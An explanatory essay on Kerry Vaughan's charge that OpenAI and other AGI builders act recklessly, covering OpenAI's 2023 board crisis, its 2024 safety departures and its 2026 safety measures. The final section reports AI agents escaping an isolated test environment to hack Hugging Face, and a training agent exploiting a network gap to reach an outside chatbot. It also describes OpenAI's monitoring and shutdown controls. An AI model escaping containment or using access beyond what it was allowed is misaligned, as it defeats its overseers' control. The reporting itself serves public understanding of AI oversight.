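# Kerry Vaughan's Criticism of OpenAI

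## Who Kerry Vaughan is and what they argued in 2022

Kerry Vaughan trained as a philosopher and worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism from 2014 to 2019. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it was an early source of money and staff for AI safety research. In 2022 Vaughan publicly criticised the organisations trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), including OpenAI. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. According to *Kerry Vaughan*, a biography on the movement's website, Vaughan holds a doctorate specialising in applied ethics and value theory. Before joining the Centre, Vaughan oversaw technology projects at a $1.5 billion foundation, and before that played poker professionally. Vaughan confirmed in a comment on the movement's online forum that they worked at Leverage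 Research after leaving the Centre. Leverage is a nonprofit institute that studies, among other things, how successful sciences developed in their early stages, according to *About Leverage Research*.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. They wanted advanced AI to benefit people in general and presented the project partly as a response to the technology's dangers. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022), quotes their founding statement, which called it "equally hard to imagine" how much human-level AI could damage society if people built or used it wrongly. The research needed more money than donors were giving, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company under the nonprofit, which let investors earn returns only up to a limit. The nonprofit's board kept the power to direct the company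 and dismiss its chief executive, an arrangement called nonprofit control. The cap lasted until 2025, when OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

### The charge of recklessness

Vaughan made the argument mostly on Twitter, and little of it survives in readable form. Vaughan's only readable words on OpenAI are one short question, which a reader copied into a forum discussion. Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician and podcaster, summarized the argument in one sentence in June 2022 and asked other people what they thought of it. Vaughan's longer forum comments deal mainly with the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. No readable post by Vaughan covers OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, its move away from nonprofit control, or the safety departures of 2024,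 including that of Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI more capable than people.

In Greenberg's summary, Vaughan held that groups which know the risks of AGI and try to make it anyway are "recklessly putting the world in danger". Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Trying to build AGI endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to it.
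2. The people trying to build it know this.
3. Knowingly imposing such a danger on others is reckless.
4. So the people trying to build AGI are acting recklessly.

The danger here is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The argument does not assume that AGI will probably kill everyone. Alexander cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of extinction from building AI too fast at 10 per cent. Risk analysts sometimes use micromorts, which are one-in-a-million chances of death. Ord's estimate would mean 100,000 micromorts for each person alive. Even if it were a hundred times too high, each person would still bear 1,000, which is a lot to impose on strangers.

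Lawyers generally use "recklessness" to mean knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is negligent instead, and a surgeon who knows that a patient may die on the table is neither reckless nor negligent if the operation is worth the risk. The charge against AI labs (the companies and institutes that develop the most capable models) therefore requires both that their people know of the danger and that they lack a good enough reason for taking the risk. Greenberg's sentence covers only the first requirement, and the replies disputed both.

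### Who at OpenAI knew

Michael Page, one of those who answered Greenberg, supported the conversation but thought its premise was wrong because people building AGI were not, on the whole, aware of the risks. This surprised Vaughan, who gave OpenAI as an example. Vaughan wrote that conversations about existential risk had seemed "pretty foundational to its creation" and so ought to have been fairly common there, and asked whether that was just not the case. Page replied "In short, correct", after a bracketed placeholder for the necessary caveats and disclaimers.

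How strong this evidence is depends on what Page had seen. Vaughan put the question as if Page had inside knowledge, and the remark about disclaimers would suit someone with ties to OpenAI, but the surviving lines do not include Page's connection to the company or spell out the caveats. This is one person's impression, though probably an informed one. A commenter in the forum discussion said something similar about DeepMind, Google's AI lab, reporting that none of the couple of people they knew there had reducing civilisation-level risk as a main motive. That is weaker support than it looks, because someone can know about a danger and still work there for other reasons.

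If Page was right, an engineer who had never heard a serious discussion of extinction risk was not knowingly imposing it, and was guilty of negligence at most. But that defense does not cover the people who set the company's direction. Altman, the chief executive, had encountered the argument. In 2015 Altman wrote on a personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line quoted in Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*. On 8 June 2022, the month of the exchange with Page, Altman recommended "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a new essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. Altman disagreed with plenty of it but called it "important and well worth reading", in a post preserved on the link-sharing site upcarta. Altman later also sent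 a draft of OpenAI's plan for AGI to an outside critic, whose notes appeared as *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*.

*Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), a defence of the company by its employee Jacob Hilton, supports the same conclusion. Hilton rejected the idea that OpenAI's leaders were dismissive of existential risk. In Hilton's account, they expected AI to improve gradually, were more hopeful than most safety researchers that experiments would show how to control it, and worried more about bad actors getting hold of it. When a critic objected that dangerous systems would look fine until it was too late for experiments to help, Hilton answered that the leaders knew most of these arguments and had come to different conclusions. This may be a fair defence of their judgement, but as a reply to Vaughan it would concede the premise about knowledge, at least for the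 leaders.

Not everyone accepted Hilton's account. One commenter had heard that somebody had to explain "inner alignment" (whether a trained system ends up pursuing the goal its makers trained it on) to a very senior person at OpenAI. Another thought that the same person had since come to take the problem seriously. This is hearsay about an unnamed individual, and it would show that the person lacked technical knowledge rather than that they were unaware AGI might be dangerous. A third commenter noted that some people who had left OpenAI had signed non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company, so their silence was weaker evidence than it would otherwise have been.

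Vaughan faced the same question of who knew what after FTX collapsed in November 2022. Vaughan said that concerns about the founder's earlier conduct had circulated widely among effective altruism's leaders, but made clear that this did not accuse them of knowing about fraud. After hearing further testimony that they found credible, Vaughan accepted that "EA leadership" had probably been too broad a category and that fewer people had known the details. The argument about AGI needs a similar correction, because members of a group don't all know the same things. The case against an executive who has written about extinction is much stronger than the case against a new hire.

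### Why they might not know, and who has to prove what

Page thought awareness was missing because nobody had laid out the case for the risks very clearly. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it is very hard to convince people that their job does more harm than good, and that better arguments do little to change this. He quoted the old line about a man whose salary depends on his not understanding something. If this is right, ignorance is a poor excuse, because the ignorant person has had every chance to learn and has a motive not to.

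The explanation is hard to test, and both sides can use it. A commenter who found the arguments for AI risk unpersuasive pointed out that people who are already worried are the ones who keep discussing it, which makes their agreement look more impressive than it is. Another participant doubted that salaries explained much, because machine-learning researchers could talk far more about AGI without coming close to having to resign, and many could easily find other work. This participant thought embarrassment was a more likely cause, since AGI sounded like science fiction and nobody wanted to be the odd one out. A former researcher at a large technology company said that bringing up AGI safety even over lunch was a faux pas, which colleagues took as a distraction and a slight on their work. This account covers only one group, which was not working on anything close to AGI. Still, it fits what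 Page said about OpenAI better than the salary theory does, because people who never discuss a subject may not know much about it.

Page also thought that anyone who says we will all die if somebody builds something carries a heavy burden of proof. The reply was that builders have a duty to check their own work, and should start checking sooner when the possible harm is graver. This lowers the threshold for investigating a claim, not for believing it. Yudkowsky had once illustrated the idea with a toll bridge, for which a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic and a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy lorries. Page's standard is reasonable for a claim of near-certain doom. But by Greenberg's account, Vaughan claimed only that there was danger, and the engineer's kind of caution seems to suit that claim better.

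### Whether building AGI does harm

Some commenters rejected the first premise, that research on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful) is clearly harmful. One described a race between knowledge and hardware, in which more knowledge makes it easier to align AI, or make it do what its makers intend, while more hardware makes it easier to build something dangerous. On this view, all research helps except work on faster chips. But better algorithms also let people build a dangerous system with less hardware, so the argument works only if research improves control over AI faster than it increases AI's power, and the commenter gave no evidence that it does.

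A former OpenAI employee, commenting under Hilton's post, said a related argument had been common inside OpenAI in its early days. According to this argument, if AI develops slowly while chips keep getting cheaper, whoever finally builds it will have a lot of spare computing power and can scale it up explosively. Faster progress now uses up that "hardware overhang" and makes later progress slower. In hindsight, the former employee thought the effect was real, and guessed that it outweighed all the extra direct work the AI safety community would have done if progress had been slower five years earlier. But they judged other downsides to be larger still, such as less time for the safety field to grow, and concluded that OpenAI had sped AI up in a way that was a significant downside it "did not adequately consider". This comes closer to supporting Vaughan than any other testimony in the dispute.

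The fear that somebody worse would build AGI first is a real justification for building it, but OpenAI's own conduct had weakened that justification by 2022. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, an essay highly critical of the labs, grants that certain reasons would make the attempt more reasonable, such as a belief that a less careful company or a rival country would otherwise get there first. OpenAI's charter makes a related promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, typically when that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Commenters under Hilton's post were unconvinced. One asked why a company worried about races would act on the worry only at the last minute. Another compared OpenAI's habit of publishing its methods to a Manhattan Project scientist posting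 centrifuge designs to Germany. Alexander, who is mostly sympathetic to the labs, wrote that OpenAI could not claim to have been avoiding a race, because its creation probably started one with DeepMind.

### Whether criticism hurts the careful labs most

In 2022, people worried about AI were also debating whether to turn on the companies at all. Alexander argued against it in an essay that does not mention Vaughan. He wrote that a campaign of shame would mostly hurt the companies "most capable of feeling shame", which at the time meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI safety researchers. If their leaders relented or their staff resigned, the lead would pass to firms like Facebook that cared less about safety. Alexander asked whether readers would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044. The companies also funded good safety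 teams and gave them access to the latest models, which a campaign could put at risk. AI researchers who felt under attack might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Alexander admitted that he made up the dates, and different dates could change the conclusion. If the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might be worth more than any amount of goodwill at OpenAI.

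Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarised these objections and argued that people had dismissed the idea of slowing AI too quickly. Grace had no firm view on whether anyone should do it, but thought the first guess ought to be "probably". Grace argued that restraint in technology is ordinary. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide, and nuclear energy and genetic modification have both advanced far more slowly than they could have. Several of these cases involve binding rules, which restrain careless firms as well as careful ones, so they do not fully answer Alexander's point about shame. Human cloning is a more relevant example, because countries barely pursue it despite having no explicit agreement, even though Grace thinks it would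 make them more competitive. Disapproval seems to have deterred more than just the few who are most sensitive to it. Far more money is at stake in AI, however, and it is hard to say how well the example applies. Alexander's objection looks strongest against campaigns that single out the labs most willing to listen. According to Greenberg's summary, Vaughan was criticising everyone who was trying to build AGI, and OpenAI was just a convenient example.

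The later essay *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) argues that OpenAI was easier to attack because it had been more forthright than other labs in its public statements, and that heavy criticism of it would teach other companies to keep quiet about existential risk. This version of the worry bears more directly on Vaughan's charge of recklessness, because that charge depends on what the builders know. Altman's public remarks about extinction are among the best evidence of this, and the charge would be much harder to make against a company whose executives had never mentioned the subject.

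## The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later. Without a readable comment from Vaughan on these events, any lesson drawn from them for the 2022 argument is an outside interpretation. The episode bears mainly on whether OpenAI's leaders were justified in the risks they took. Their case would be stronger if someone else could stop them, as the nonprofit's board was supposed to be able to do. According to DailyAI, Altman had pointed to this structure to reassure people who worried about AI, but his quick return raises doubts about whether the board could stop him.

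### From dismissal to return

The board had six members that Friday. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were outside directors. Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid" with them (Robison, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, 2023) but gave no examples. Brockman quit in response, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

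Fortune (2023) reported that by Saturday evening angry investors were campaigning to bring Altman back, although nobody outside the board could say what he had done. Microsoft, the largest investor, had received no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear that Altman and his colleagues could join Microsoft if they were unable to return to OpenAI, according to Mollman (2023).

On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to get Altman reinstated, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Good Morning America reported that nearly all of OpenAI's 800 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned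 and he returned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed too.

The two sides reached a deal on the night of 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive but without a seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers. In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor said that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board and that a committee would oversee an independent review. Altman added that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

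### Why the board could not make the dismissal hold

The directors never lost their legal power. Four of them remained after Altman and Brockman had gone, and when Sutskever changed his mind, the other three still outnumbered him. Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board. But dismissing Altman only removed him from his job, and the directors had no comparable control over the staff, money and computers that OpenAI needed to function.

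OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft for money and computing power. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion since 2019 but had delivered only part of it, and Mollman questioned whether OpenAI could keep going without more of both. GeekWire reported that Nadella later testified that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and that it had also taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI". According to The American Bazaar, he worried that OpenAI's staff would "leave en masse", which would have hurt both companies, and he helped Altman return.

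Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat to leave believable and removed most of what the board might have gained by holding out. At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever described the exchange in sworn testimony in October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but at that point his own answer was "definitely" no. There is a reasonable case for Toner's view, since a charity whose purpose is safe AGI shouldn't preserve a company that it believes is making AGI less safe. But OpenAI's collapse in November 2023 would probably have sent most of its researchers to Microsoft, where they could have continued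 much the same work without a nonprofit board overseeing them.

All this supports the view that nonprofit control was weak in practice. Toby Ord, quoted by DailyAI, said that the board had the power "on paper", but much of it seemed to belong to Altman personally, the employees and Microsoft. If OpenAI's leaders justified their risk-taking partly by saying that a board could stop them, that justification was weaker than it had seemed, which helps Vaughan's case.

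The directors did win some concessions. They kept Altman off the new board at first, kept one of the people who had voted against him on it, and secured a review. The new board's independence is less clear. In 2026, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman on his conditions for returning, which included removing the old directors and vetting their replacements with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. This one failure is also hard to generalise from, because the directors gave the staff almost no reason to side with them. A board with a public and well-documented case might have kept enough people to survive.

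Even if the dismissal had succeeded, it would not have addressed Vaughan's criticism. During that weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea and that his fellow directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger might have put more cautious people in charge, but they would still have been trying to build AGI, which was what Vaughan objected to.

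### What the board knew and how it explained itself

Most of the evidence about the board's reasons came out long after the staff had taken sides. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had spent years making the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events and in some cases "outright lying". The directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Toner also said that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

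More details emerged through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). McCauley and Toner both testified about the dismissal. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). Altman disputed this, testifying that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about "the misunderstandings".

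Sutskever was the insider who made the dismissal possible. He had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, but waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He testified at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The outside directors asked him to put his concerns in writing, and he gave them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks. He kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them.

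A dispute about Toner may explain some of the hurry. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman reprimanded her and began approaching other directors about replacing her. A person familiar with the board's discussions told *The New Yorker* that some of the directors compared notes and concluded that he had misrepresented their views to one another. Someone familiar with Altman's side said that he admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. But Sutskever testified that he thought the paper came close to being "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that he had at one point supported Toner's removal.

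Murati's testimony supports the complaint about honesty. She said that Altman would tell one person one thing and "completely the opposite" to another, and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also testified that Altman was not telling the truth when he told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release, as Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, recalled that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony supports Toner's account less strongly than a neutral witness's would. Sutskever and Murati both run their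 own AI companies, but Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI when he gave his deposition and thought that it was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little obvious reason to damage it.

The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the executives whose experiences he described, and when a lawyer asked why not, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." Murati told him that Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behaviour, which she had heard from another executive, and Sutskever did not check it. The memo also had a section on the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a version of OpenAI's main model, but Sutskever later realised that he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters. Murati has since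 confirmed under oath the central complaint about Altman's honesty, which makes the directors' judgement look better, but they could have asked more people at the time.

The directors could also have told people more. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, wanted Altman to stay and pressed them for a fuller justification. Nadella couldn't get clear answers from them and called the affair "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. The directors may have thought a long list of small deceptions would persuade nobody, or they may have been protecting the executives who had complained. Either reason would be understandable, but the staff had to decide whether to side with a leader they knew, and without examples they could not assess the accusation against him. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and put this down to the board's inexperience.

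WilmerHale, the outside law firm that the new board hired in December 2023, reached a similar verdict on the process after interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had accurately described its reasons and acted within its discretion, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a fairly mild defence of Altman, since a board may have good reason to dismiss someone it isn't obliged to dismiss. OpenAI did not release a full report, and the new directors, who had an interest in moving on, used the findings to express full confidence in him. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for *The New Yorker*, said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*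 that some people inside the company felt things had been covered up or deliberately left undocumented.

According to the summary, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This counts against the popular story that the directors had seen something frightening in the laboratory, and it means the dismissal was not a finding of recklessness in Vaughan's sense. Honesty and safety are still hard to separate here, because outside directors rely on executives to tell them such things as whether a new model has passed its safety review. If Murati's account is right, Altman gave her false information on that very subject while she was in charge of the technology. A board could reasonably lose trust in a chief executive over something like this without thinking the model itself was dangerous.

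### Whether the staff's trust was earned

Many people at OpenAI thought the board was wrong about Altman. Chelsea Voss, an engineer who had joined in 2019 to work on alignment, wrote on Twitter on 21 November that Altman and Brockman had earned Voss's trust "over and over and over again" across four years. Voss felt safe speaking frankly to them, thought they listened well to different perspectives, and urged the directors to consider the value the company had created for millions of people. This testimony is useful because Voss had worked on making AI safe, the subject on which critics most distrusted the leadership, but it is one person's experience. Geoffrey Irving, who had recruited Voss to the alignment team, had apparently formed a different impression, since a reader asked Voss whether Irving was wrong or had had different experiences.

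Criticism of the board from outside the company focused more on results. In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Vinod Khosla argued that the directors did not understand how entrepreneurs innovate and that misplaced concern about existential risk was holding back human potential. Khosla had a financial stake, since his firm had invested in OpenAI, and his complaint about existential risk fits poorly with WilmerHale's later finding that the board acted for other reasons.

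The staff letter is weaker evidence of trust in Altman than the number of signatures suggests, because employees had other reasons to sign it. Many owned equity that would have lost much of its value if OpenAI had fallen apart, as one reader pointed out to Voss, and few people want to be among the handful who refuse to sign a letter their colleagues have signed. A signature is also poor evidence of any one person's opinion of Altman. Sutskever had written 52 pages accusing him of dishonesty, and testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati gave a similar reason for her efforts that week, saying that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Voss seems to have trusted Altman sincerely, and no doubt many others did too, but we can't tell how many from the number of signatures.

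## The departures of safety staff in 2024

Vaughan left no readable comment on the 2024 departures either, so any account of what they show about the 2022 argument is again someone else's interpretation. In 2022, Michael Page had doubted that most people building AGI knew about the dangers. That was much harder to maintain about OpenAI by July 2023, when the company announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI wrote that such AI could lead to human extinction and that it did not yet have a way to control it. After that, the main question was whether OpenAI was taking enough care to justify the risk, and the people it had hired to reduce that risk were well placed to judge.

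### Who left and what they said

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team together, both announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving. Sutskever called OpenAI's growth "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI, Silicon Republic reported. Leike at first posted only "I resigned", according to Fortune (2024). Three days later he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He said he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also called building machines smarter than people "an inherently dangerous endeavor".

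The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation shocked him and others on the team. OpenAI was splitting up the team and merging it into other groups.

Sutskever's praise is hard to take at face value after his memo about Altman, and his stake in the company gave him a reason to be polite. Still, he could have thanked his colleagues without mentioning safety. Leike's statement is more specific, and he gained little by antagonizing his former employer. Altman didn't dispute it, and replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do and that it was committed to doing it.

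Both men kept working to build advanced AI. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Their departures are therefore better evidence against OpenAI than against building AGI at all.

Daniel Kokotajlo's position was closer to Vaughan's. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. In August he told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. Those who had left included John Schulman, one of the company's founders, and the researchers Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Kokotajlo described them as giving up individually, without coordination.

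The numbers are one former employee's estimate, and they depend on whom he counted. During the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, put the number of people working on safety much higher, at about 200, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He included the staff who build guardrails, run evaluations, write the rules for how models should behave and investigate problems. Both men could be right, since many of these jobs have little to do with the risk of losing control of a very capable AI. Kolter also said that other teams were doing some of the research of the Superalignment and AGI readiness teams, both of which OpenAI had dissolved.

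### The promise of computing power

OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Computing power was what the team most needed, because researchers use a lot of it to train and test large models. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the amount would not grow with OpenAI's supply. If that supply later grew fivefold, the team's allocation would be only 4 per cent of the new total.

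Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The report relied on about half a dozen unnamed people who knew how the team worked, and Leike's public complaint supports it. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so it could no longer defend the shortfall by saying that most of the four years remained.

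In August 2024 Altman described the commitment as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". This version is looser because it could cover work that any company selling a chatbot would need to do anyway, such as stopping it from giving abusive answers. If OpenAI justified building AGI partly by its research on controlling AGI, moving computing resources from that research to ordinary product safety would weaken the justification even if the total stayed the same.

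### What former employees were free to say

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which they earned gradually by staying. Employees normally expect to keep their vested equity, the part they have already earned, when they leave. The programmer Simon Willison reposted a summary of OpenAI's exit agreement by Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen it. The agreement included a lifelong non-disparagement clause and barred former employees from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the equity made up most of his family's wealth.

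Altman responded on 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Piper then reported that company documents bearing his signature gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back. Not having read them closely would be a poor excuse for a chief executive whose company was threatening its own staff. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from the non-disparagement clause unless that clause was mutual.

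OpenAI's threat to take departing employees' equity could work without being carried out, so praise from people who left before late May 2024 is weak evidence of what they thought. Sutskever's statement of confidence dates from this period. Leike's criticism does too, but it is more credible because it might have cost him money.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They wanted the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation and to stop using exit agreements to suppress those concerns. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important. The newsletter writer thezvi covered the letter and the fallout from the exit agreements in *OpenAI #8*.

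### Other reasons for leaving

Distrust was only one of the reasons people left. Schulman also went to Anthropic, in August 2024, and said he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to it. His account contradicts Leike's fairly directly, and it deserves more weight than Sutskever's praise because it came after OpenAI had dropped the exit terms.

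OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, reportedly for leaking. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that managers had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security.

Kokotajlo's count would also be more informative alongside the departure rate among OpenAI's other researchers. Rivals were offering AI researchers large sums in 2024, and some would have left even if everybody had trusted the company. But ordinary turnover doesn't explain why both leaders of the safety staff left and OpenAI then disbanded their team.

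Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, left in October 2024. He wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and he spoke well of much of the company's work. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and he thought OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree.

In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), Brundage wrote that companies' interests differ from society's, and that companies find it hard to make credible promises about safety or to check one another's. A lab that slows down can't be sure that its rivals will, so all of them have a reason to spend less on preventing harm, including catastrophic harm. Brundage thought regulation could help. Labs could cut corners for these reasons without anyone being dishonest, which makes OpenAI's leaders look less like villains. But it doesn't clear them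 of Vaughan's charge, because an executive who understands that competition is pushing the company to take risks with other people's lives, and who keeps competing, is taking those risks knowingly.

Brundage became more critical in March 2025, when OpenAI described its earlier caution over GPT-2, an early text generator, as the product of an outdated way of thinking. The company had released the model in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Brundage, who had worked on the release, accused OpenAI of rewriting its history and argued that the staged release was exactly what it now claimed to believe in. He also feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on people who worried about a model, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted.

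Robert Trager, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had not shown that its new standards were better than the earlier ones. Another critic, Hamza Chaudhry, called its approach "reckless experimenting". Chaudhry's language is close to Vaughan's, but he and Trager objected more narrowly to how OpenAI tested and released its models. A more careful company could have satisfied them while still building AGI.

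### OpenAI's safety commitments in 2026

OpenAI tightened its rules after July 2026, when AI agents it was testing escaped an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the breach and early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The company had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," Altman said. More safety staff had left by then, including the head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers.

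The new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models needed to run. This did not fulfil the 2023 promise. OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing it was monitoring, and monitoring a model for bad behaviour is different from research into making it trustworthy. But the pause slowed the company down, and is the best evidence in this period that OpenAI will sometimes put safety ahead of speed.

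In September the company went further and wrote that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls these an "aspirational north star".

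OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes its current safety system. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the system in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without internet access, and a central control system can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order.

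An incident on 20 September shows why the speed matters. An agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

Any employee can now propose that OpenAI publicly disclose a safety incident, which is a real change for a company that threatened its former employees' equity in 2024. But if people disagree about publishing, an internal safety group decides. The admission about alignment is uncomfortable because OpenAI gave the Superalignment team four years to solve the core of that problem, and more than three had passed.

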